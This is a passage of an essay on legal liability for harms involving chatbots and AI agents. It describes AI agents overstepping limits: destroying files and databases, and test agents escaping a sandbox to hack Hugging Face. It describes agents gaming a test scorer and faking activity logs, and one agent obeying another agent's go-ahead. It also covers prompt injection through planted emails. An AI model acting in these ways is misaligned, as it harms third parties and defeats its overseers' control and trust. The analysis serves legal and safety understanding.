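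A company would gain nothing by leaving the ban out, because the court asks what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. The ban can also help OpenAI at the next stage, because a company that foresees a danger, forbids the dangerous use and builds reasonable safeguards may have taken enough care. These points weaken the objection that using a company's warnings against it seems unfair and might encourage companies to write fewer of them.

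The dispute would then be about how good the safeguards were. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that they "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", a statement that Mall quotes in her complaint. For example, a chatbot might refer someone to a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer it should have refused. This later statement does not prove what the company knew in April, but tests with long conversations might have revealed the problem before release. A safeguard that weakens in long conversations is more like the shield in *Hoover*, which ordinary work could break, than the gate in *Robinson*, which a customer cut open.

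### Did the breach or the design cause the death?

Causation is probably the hardest part of the case for the Raines. They have to show that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently, and OpenAI has evidence of other causes. It cites his earlier suicidal thoughts and his messages saying he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

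Some of this evidence also helps the parents. OpenAI can describe Adam's history because he told ChatGPT about it, so its system had the information while he was still alive. If ChatGPT urged him to get help more than 100 times, it responded to signs of danger that often and the conversations still continued. The parents could argue that a safer product would have ended the conversations or alerted his family. The alert looks like the stronger argument, because OpenAI blames the people around Adam for not responding, and an alert would have given his parents a reason to respond.

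OpenAI is also wrong to treat Adam's breach of its rules and ChatGPT's design as alternatives. The conversation included both Adam's messages and ChatGPT's answers, and a California jury could find both misuse and a defective design, much as the jury in *Benavides* blamed both the driver and Tesla. The misuse defence is therefore weak as a complete answer to the Raines' claims. It has a better chance of reducing what OpenAI has to pay, though the jury would have to decide how much fault, if any, to assign to a boy of 16.

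### Section 230, free speech and whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI also argues that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars the Raines' claims. This American law protects online services from civil claims over content that somebody else provided, which is why people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. ChatGPT composes its own answers, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that those answers are somebody else's content. Plaintiffs try to avoid the issue by suing over design features instead.

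If Section 230 doesn't apply, a developer can still dispute duty, injury and causation, according to lawyers writing on the legal publishing site Mondaq. They cite a suit against the gambling company DraftKings, in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addiction because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. A similar rule in California would threaten the claims of plaintiffs who say ChatGPT harmed them only psychologically, but not those of families whose relatives died.

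The free-speech defence comes from *Garcia*, an earlier case about a chatbot's conversations with a minor. Character.AI, the chatbot's developer, compared the suit to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, as slides from George Mason University (2026) show. The judge let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case settled, so that question is left for another court.

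Treating a chatbot's output as speech would not settle whether the developer is liable. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Law that some speech has no constitutional protection and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). Free speech is also a better defence against claims about what a chatbot wrote than against claims about a missing age check.

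In the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the court agrees, the plaintiffs lose their strict liability claims. Courts have disagreed about whether social media is a product or a service. A California court dismissed a design claim in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state examined each feature separately. Examining features separately makes more sense for a chatbot, since a parental control is much more like part of a product than a conversation about philosophy is.

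### When the user harms somebody else

On 17 April 2025 Phoenix Ikner shot and killed two people at Florida State University and injured others, including Mall. She alleges that he had extensive conversations with ChatGPT about mass shootings in the days and hours before the attack. She also alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons in pictures he uploaded and answered questions about the campus. She believes OpenAI should have refused, interrupted or reported these conversations.

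In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, the widow of a man killed in the attack disputed OpenAI's separate First Amendment argument, telling a federal court that the amendment could not shield the company's conduct (*Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

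James Gates, a North Carolina man who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman on 5 November 2026. He claims that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder, and lists nine causes of action, according to the Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). In April an anonymous woman had sued over a former boyfriend who allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her friends, family and clients. She says he could not have produced such convincing documents so quickly without the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

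OpenAI has to use the misuse defence differently in these cases. A victim whom someone else shot or poisoned did not misuse ChatGPT, so the damages can't be reduced on that ground. A user's agreement to OpenAI's terms also doesn't mean that the victim accepted the risk. OpenAI can still argue that the fault lies with the criminal.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates have sued. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT made her seem to Soelberg like an enemy who threatened his life (Fortune, 2025). Its suit is one of the twelve coordinated cases, while Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court.

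OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the other suit. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because whether ChatGPT's encouragement of delusions caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled only on whether both suits could continue. OpenAI could still try to reduce what Soelberg's estate recovers by arguing that he misused ChatGPT, but his mother, Adams, was not the user.

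### What changes when the user intends a crime

When a user plans a crime, misuse is easy to show, and the user deserves most of the blame. But the crime can still be foreseeable, and a foreseeable crime usually isn't a superseding cause. OpenAI, for example, trains ChatGPT to refuse some requests because it expects people to make them.

Whether the system also failed is often harder to decide. Someone who asks when a student union is busiest may want to avoid the lunch queue, and refusing to answer would make a chatbot less useful and hardly safer. But after hours of conversation about mass shootings, the same question could suggest that the user is planning an attack. The plaintiffs therefore have a stronger case if they rely on the whole conversation, which could have shown why the user was asking each harmless-looking question.

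Mall goes further and alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That will be difficult to prove, because people committed similar attacks long before chatbots existed. She would do better to identify a particular answer that made this attack deadlier, or a moment when intervening would probably have stopped it.

### Is there a duty to warn of a user's plans?

American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who should recognise that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the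 intended victim.

A chatbot developer does not treat its users, and nobody could have named Ikner's victims beforehand. A Florida appeals court also refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, and the federal court hearing the Florida State University suits would normally apply Florida law. OpenAI's denial of a duty to warn is therefore a serious defence to the claim that it should have reported the shooter. It does not address the separate claim that ChatGPT helped him, because answering a criminal's questions is different from staying silent about a planned crime.

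The claim that OpenAI "could not have known" is also ambiguous. Perhaps no employee read the conversations, but the company's system processed every message. In the August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that when users seem to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who may contact the police about an imminent threat. It did not then refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Mall relies on this description, but would have to show that the same process existed in April, when the shooting happened.

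Reporting every suspicious conversation to the police would be a bad rule. Suppose 70 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users are planning an attack, and a detector catches all of them but also flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag about 70,000 innocent people a week, or 1,000 for every real attacker. The police could not investigate them all, and many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if doing so might lead to a police visit.

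Reviewers can make that number much smaller. If a reviewer reads a detailed plan and does nothing, OpenAI can no longer say it could not have known, and the case for a duty to act is much stronger. But if that duty began only when an employee read the conversation, a company could avoid it by employing no reviewers. A court could prevent this by asking what a reasonable developer's monitoring would have found, and whether anyone could then have acted in time.

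## AI agents that act outside their instructions

The user of an AI agent sets a goal and leaves the system to choose the steps. Harm can therefore happen before anyone has checked those steps, whereas a chatbot's user can read an answer before acting on it. Harm can also follow from a lawful request. Someone who asks an agent to get a refund on a hotel booking has done nothing wrong, even if the agent gets the money by inventing an illness.

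This makes misuse harder to identify. In the mould case, the AI company's lawyer could compare the tenant's question with the terms of use. An agent's instructions show what its user wanted, but the harm comes from a step the user didn't choose and may not have known about. A court would also have to ask what limits the user set, which passwords and permissions the agent had, and whether anyone else had given it instructions.

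### A vague instruction carried out badly

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to free up space on her firm's server, and the agent deletes the largest folder, which holds the only copy of ten years of client records. A new employee would have asked before deleting them. The manager could reasonably expect the same from an agent sold as an office assistant, so by that standard the system failed, even though it did free up space.

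The developer would answer that she gave the agent an administrator's password when it needed much less access, and that the firm kept no backup. Both points are fair, and a jury could reduce the damages because of them. Her best reply is that having the agent ask first would have cost almost nothing. If one such deletion in 100,000 destroys data worth $200,000, the expected loss is $2 per deletion, while ten seconds of her time at $60 an hour costs about 17 cents. Under Learned Hand's formula, the developer should have made the agent ask, at least before irreversible deletions. Her loss is purely financial, though, so she might have to sue under her contract with the developer, which may limit what she can recover.

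In July 2026, several software developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without authorisation, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor attributes the losses to how the system interpreted its instructions and permissions. The entry is a short summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence about what each user had asked for.

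OpenAI had warned of such risks. The warning gave users a reason to keep backups, but it is also evidence that OpenAI foresaw the danger. Courts such as the one in *Klopp* don't always treat a warning as enough when a cheap design change would have helped.

A user who set a clear limit has a stronger case than the office manager. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

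### An instruction planted by an outsider

Suppose the office manager's agent also sorts the firm's email. A stranger sends a message that tells any AI agent reading it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

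The stranger misused the system without being its customer or accepting its terms. The manager had only asked it to tidy her email. The system also failed, because she could reasonably expect it to follow her instructions and not those in the emails she received.

The developer could argue that the stranger's crime was a superseding cause, but that is unlikely to succeed because researchers have written publicly about prompt injection since 2022 and any developer of agents should expect it. A better argument would be that no filter catches every planted instruction. The manager could then point to a precaution that works regardless of what prompted the agent to send the email, such as blocking attachments to addresses the firm has never used.

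She may still recover little. A jury could put most of the fault on the stranger. In states where each party pays only its own share, she would then have to collect most of the damages from someone she probably can't find.

### An agent that breaks its limits: the Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of agents exceeding their limits is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack by having each agent try to break into a target program inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had told the models to hack, as KQED reported, but nobody had told them to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

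OpenAI had not given many of these agents internet access or any means of communicating with each other, but they obtained both. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), from 7 to 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

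The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating and mistakenly expected the scorer to reject those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer never checked how an agent had found an answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

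The design of the test contributed to this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely.

Some agents recorded in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One paused for that reason, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go, which it treated as permission. This resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents. Other agents refused to take part, which weakens any claim that the models could not recognise the limit, but doesn't show that any particular agent would have reliably respected it.

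Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, and it notified the police. It recognised that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know whose they were. It thought an attacker had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used a freely available model that had none. Hugging Face mistook an AI system's failure for malicious use because the two looked the same from outside. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

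OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the models, since it had built them and set their task. No customer misused them. The models behaved in a way OpenAI did not intend, so this was a failure. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies when it ran such tests. If that is true, its staff used the system outside the conditions OpenAI had set, which would make the case careless misuse as well. But a company that is both developer and user can't shift responsibility from one role to the other, so the dispute is about how much care it took.

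### California's suit and OpenAI's reply

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on such tests.

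The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which means interfering with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. These claims fit this case better than the usual claims after an accident. A negligence claim would face courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. Strict product liability normally requires a commercial sale, and the model behind most of the attack was never for sale. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI describes that model as internal only.) GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers did use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

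Bonta wants an order changing how OpenAI works, the return of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count far more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled the public, such as one for each misleading message. Even so, the order would probably matter more than the money.

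A public-interest law nonprofit had already sued OpenAI in a California court over the same attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to restrain them. Actual knowledge is harder to prove than foreseeability.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. OpenAI also pointed out that it had published a technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It took these steps after the attack, so they are relevant to what a court should order now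 but do little to answer the claim that it was careless in July.

### Do earlier incidents make the attack foreseeable?

Three days after disclosing its part in the attack, OpenAI called it "unprecedented" (Fortune, 2026), while California calls it entirely foreseeable. Both descriptions could be accurate. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack on another company, but the relevant risk was broader. Agents trained and tested on hacking might get out of a test and attack other people's computers, which sandboxes exist in large part to prevent.

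OpenAI had also seen signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams observed an agent using a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity had caused an outage. It rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the message board, and resumed the tests. The agents soon had another message board and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

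OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or appreciate its importance. That may explain the mistake, but it is a weak legal defence because courts generally treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company. Otherwise, a company could claim it did not foresee a harm by keeping its teams from talking to each other.

There is better evidence on OpenAI's side. The company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown security flaws. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk, one of the outside investigators also called the incident "absolutely wild" and described what had surprised her. If an expert on AI risk was surprised, a jury might hesitate to say that any reasonable company would have foreseen the incident. But she was reacting to the details of the agents' behaviour, including how they cooperated,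 and a defendant can be liable without having foreseen the details.

The dispute over breach looks worse for OpenAI. It had a reason to reduce the models' safeguards, since it couldn't learn much about what a model can do if the model refused to try. In later tests, the instructions and software that accompany its public product reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but they might also have changed what the test measured. Monitoring doesn't have that drawback, at least if it doesn't intervene. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of danger, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the system it had in late August, after it had studied the attack, so the version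 available in July might have done worse. Still, extending existing software to some of the company's most dangerous tests seems a small effort compared with the harm it might have prevented.

The other incidents help California only if they happened before the attack, because later ones can't show what OpenAI should have expected in July. They need not have been frequent. Eighty incidents may be a tiny fraction of the tests a large laboratory runs, but a company that runs enough tests should expect rare incidents to occur.

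Later incidents would make it hard for OpenAI to call another escape a surprise in the next dispute. By early September, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had also written to several internet sites without permission, though only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Bonta complained that it had still not given details of dozens of others (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

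The incidents also put other developers on notice. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has identified the problem suggests that it was no worse than its competitors, but is also an admission that the danger was well known. Courts don't have to accept an industry's usual precautions as adequate.

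OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident with the internet sites sooner because it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and discussed it in research publications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In 2026, misalignment began to affect other people's computers. A company that has published research on a danger can't easily argue that it had no reason to expect it.

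### The autonomy defence and California's AB 316

OpenAI described the attack as a case of agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed". A defendant could use that fact to raise an *autonomy defence*, arguing that no person is liable because the AI system acted on its own. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting something similar, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the autonomy defence succeeded, the victim would have nobody to sue, since the system cannot be a defendant.

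California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law covers users, so if clients sued the office manager's firm over their lost records, it could not argue that the agent alone had lost them.

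Under AB 316, defendants keep their other defences and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. The law therefore does not make anyone strictly liable.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that "the agent did it by itself" but lets them argue that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it". These arguments are hard to tell apart because they rely on much the same evidence. A court could separate them by asking whether the argument is about the system or the defendant. The system's independence is no excuse, but what the developer could have known and done is relevant to whether it was careless. A developer that proved its agent's behaviour was unforeseeable could still win, so AB 316 does less for victims than Abungu's proposal to presume that developers owe a duty for injuries their agents cause.

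Even without the law, few judges would have accepted the autonomy defence. The law probably mainly affects arguments, like Benhamou and Ferland's, that an AI system's unexpected act is something like a superseding cause. A developer in California now has to argue about foreseeability directly.

How AB 316 applies to Bonta's own suit is less clear. The law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff in that suit is the people of California, not Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the law therefore doesn't cover the suit. That argument would do little to help OpenAI, because Bonta is suing over the company's decisions about testing, and the agent's independence wouldn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI left it unsupervised.

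### The responsibility gap

Laws like AB 316 settle what a defendant may argue in court. They don't settle whether anyone deserves blame, which philosophers had been debating for two decades before the Hugging Face attack. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). One of his examples is a lift that learns from the pattern of its passengers' journeys and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses a meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do that. In outline, the argument is:

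1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. Some machines learn rules that nobody wrote, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control everything they do.
3. Makers and users are therefore not responsible for the actions they could not predict or control.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

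Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he did not think feasible, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The first premise is close to the knowledge and control conditions that Porter and colleagues set for blame, and the fourth is consistent with their view that an AI system cannot deserve blame. The second premise links prediction and control too closely. A zookeeper can control a tiger with a cage without being able to predict its movements. Similarly, OpenAI could not predict which agent would attack what, but it could stop the tests, and it did so when it understood what was happening.

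Those who reply to Matthias usually accept that nobody controlled the harmful act, but they base responsibility on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but he could have decided not to drive. Likewise, a developer that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable, or tests one without watching it, understands what it is choosing and could choose otherwise. It can therefore deserve blame for the choice and be liable for the consequences. This reply requires only a weaker version of the first premise, in which people must be able to foresee and control the risk, rather than the particular act, to be responsible.

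Holding people accountable for their choices works well for the Hugging Face attack, where the questionable choices were ordinary human ones: resuming the tests after an outage and leaving the monitoring off. It works less well when a developer tests carefully and limits what its agent can do, but the agent still does something terrible once in a billion tasks, because the developer's choice to release it may have been reasonable.

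The philosopher John Danaher has defended a version of the gap that the reply doesn't answer. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), he argues that people who suffer a serious wrong look for someone who deserves punishment, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who does. Strict liability can compensate the victim, but it doesn't show that whoever pays deserves punishment. Blaming the developer for taking a risk doesn't fully close the gap either. Suppose two developers run equally careless tests, and only one developer's agents attack somebody. Like Cardi's two drunk friends, the developers deserve the same blame for carelessness, so that blame doesn't cover the attack itself.

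This matters in criminal law. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only when someone does it knowingly. If 700 people had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged each of them. The agents' recorded reasoning sometimes included statements that the attack was unauthorised, but a court can't convict an agent, because it isn't a person. A court can convict people at OpenAI, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that any of them meant to attack Hugging Face or knew about the attack while it was going on.

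Danaher is right that nobody may deserve to be punished as a hacker, but someone may still deserve punishment. The law often punishes people for taking a risk even when they did not intend the harm, as it did the safety driver in the Uber case. A legislature could make it an offence to test dangerous agents recklessly. Such a law would not punish a careful developer whose agent did something nobody could reasonably have prevented. Victims may find that hard to accept, as they may after an accident with an ordinary machine when everyone took proper care.

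## Finding out afterwards whether the user or the system was at fault

Both lawyers in the mould case rely on facts that somebody has to recover after the accident. A screenshot of the last answer can't show whether the tenant asked one ordinary question or rephrased it four times until the assistant gave the answer she wanted.

An investigator would start with the full record of inputs and outputs. This includes everything the tenant typed and the assistant wrote, as well as text she never saw, such as the chain's standing instructions to the assistant and the catalogue entries it looked up. If those entries included the label warnings, the assistant had the right information and still gave a dangerous answer. If the search missed the warnings, the fault may lie in software that the chain set up.

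The investigator also needs the exact version of the model and its settings, because one product name can cover several models. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o two weeks after Adam Raine's death and then withdrew it. A test of GPT-4o is good evidence about his conversations only if it uses the version he used.

How the warnings appeared on the tenant's own screen also matters, because a warning that the server sent may have been hidden under a button on her phone.

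### Why it is hard to repeat what an AI system did

With these records, an investigator can try to reproduce the behaviour. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the assistant recommends the dangerous mixture once in every 200 times somebody asks about mould. An expert who asks 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a developer repeats the question 20 times and gets only safe answers, that is weak evidence that the assistant never recommends the mixture.

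The log already proves what the assistant told this tenant. The repeated runs show how often the assistant gives the same advice to people who ask in good faith, and therefore whether the developer should have found the problem in testing.

Asking the system to explain itself is less useful. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Researchers can also use external tools to try to explain a model's decisions, but *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) warns that such explanations can be unstable and may not be enough to prove causation.

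The developer or deployer usually holds the best records and has an interest in the outcome. In *Benavides*, the victims' side had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla said it couldn't find. Ordinary repairs can also destroy evidence, as when OpenAI rebuilt a service in July 2026 and wiped its agents' message board. Some of those agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An investigator therefore needs at least one record that the system could not alter.

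### Toyota: the wrong pedal or the wrong code

In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer, Mark Saylor, and three members of his family. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals, but these faults did not explain every report of a car accelerating by itself. Some critics blamed the electronic throttle, in which the pedal only sends a signal to a computer. Another explanation was that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake.

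The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA's engineers to examine the electronics. In February 2011, the engineers reported that they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the high-speed incidents. They added that the lack of proof did not rule out such a fault.

NHTSA also read the crash data recorders, which save speed and pedal data from the last few seconds before an impact. In August 2010 it told Congress that it had examined 58 cars whose drivers reported sudden acceleration, and that 35 of the recorders showed no braking. This is strong evidence that many drivers had used the wrong pedal. But a recorder that gets its accelerator reading from the car's own computer can't fully rule out a fault in that computer.

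*Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) concerned a crash in September 2007. Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake and left a skid mark about 150 feet long before hitting an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's source code under tight security for well over a year. He testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle while the throttle was open, and that the car's safety checks might not catch it. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed this car's memory was protected against such errors. He couldn't show that the fault had happened in Bookout's car, because it would have left no trace. The jury found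 Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

NASA and the jury could both have been right. NASA looked for proof that the electronics had caused a pattern of incidents, while the jury had to decide whether a software fault was the more likely explanation of one crash.

Suppose 95% of crashes involving unexpected acceleration come from pedal mistakes, so the odds are 19 to 1 against a fault before anyone examines the car. If a long skid mark is 40 times as likely when the driver is braking against a runaway throttle as when the driver has confused the pedals, the odds become 40 to 19 in favour of a fault, or about 68%. The figure of 40 is an assumption, and the two sides would argue about it. A driver who has confused the pedals may also pull the parking brake, in which case the skid mark is much weaker evidence of a fault.

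Barr could read the code because people had written it. An expert who spent as long reading a trained model's weights would probably not find an equivalent of the faulty task he found, so a claimant in an AI case depends more on testing and records of what the system did.

### Horizon: when the courts trusted the computer

From 1999 the British Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Errors in Horizon made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the missing money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. It also prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data, most of them brought by the Post Office. Prosecutors had mistaken the system's failure for malicious misuse by its users.

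The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions based on Horizon data in April 2021, and the UK and Scottish parliaments quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

A legal presumption had helped the prosecutors. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because it burdened routine cases. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge the presumption needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records of known errors and disclosed far too little to defendants.

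Jo Hamilton, who ran a Post Office branch in Hampshire, saw her shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, so an entry in a sub-postmaster's accounts didn't prove that she or her staff had made it.

The legal presumption that a computer was working correctly still applied in January 2025, when the UK's Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it. The presumption makes sense for a simple device that an official body has tested, such as a breathalyser, but it is much harder to justify for software that changes every few weeks and whose faults only the supplier can see. If a court applied it to an AI agent's activity log, a user accused of ordering a fraudulent payment might have to prove that the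 agent had misread her instructions.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. In most civil claims the injured person has to show that a defect or carelessness probably caused the harm, so lost records tend to favour the developer. Lost records can also hurt the developer, because a developer that blames misuse often has to prove it, as OpenAI must if it relies on the full misuse defence in California.

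Criminal prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the Horizon cases show how much a presumption can weaken that protection. In civil cases, a contract or a signature can move the burden of proof onto the user. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, had to prove that his branch's accounts were wrong because he had signed them. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to pay nearly £26,000, plus about £321,000 in costs.

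The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, shifts part of the burden to the company. It applies to products, including software, placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. A company may get a similar order against the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence for its defence.

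The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In technically complex cases where the claimant faces excessive difficulties proving her claim even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, if she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

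### A cleaning robot and a baby stroller

One hypothetical case from Fernández Llorca and colleagues shows what the directive might change. A fleet of robots cleans a pedestrian area while an employee supervises several of them from a control room. Somebody parks a colourful stroller in front of an advertising banner with similar colours and looks into a shop window. A robot drives into the stroller, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

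The collision could have many causes. The vision system may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. The supplier may have released an update that raised the confidence the robot needed before treating something as an obstacle, because earlier versions avoided dirt they should have cleaned. The supplier may also have been slow to release a fix, or the operator slow to install it. Perhaps the supervisor wasn't watching, or the control room's displays were confusing. Vandals could have put stickers on the banner to deceive the vision system, or a hacker could have taken over the robot. These causes include system failure, careless misuse and an outsider's attack, and they would all look the same to a passer-by.

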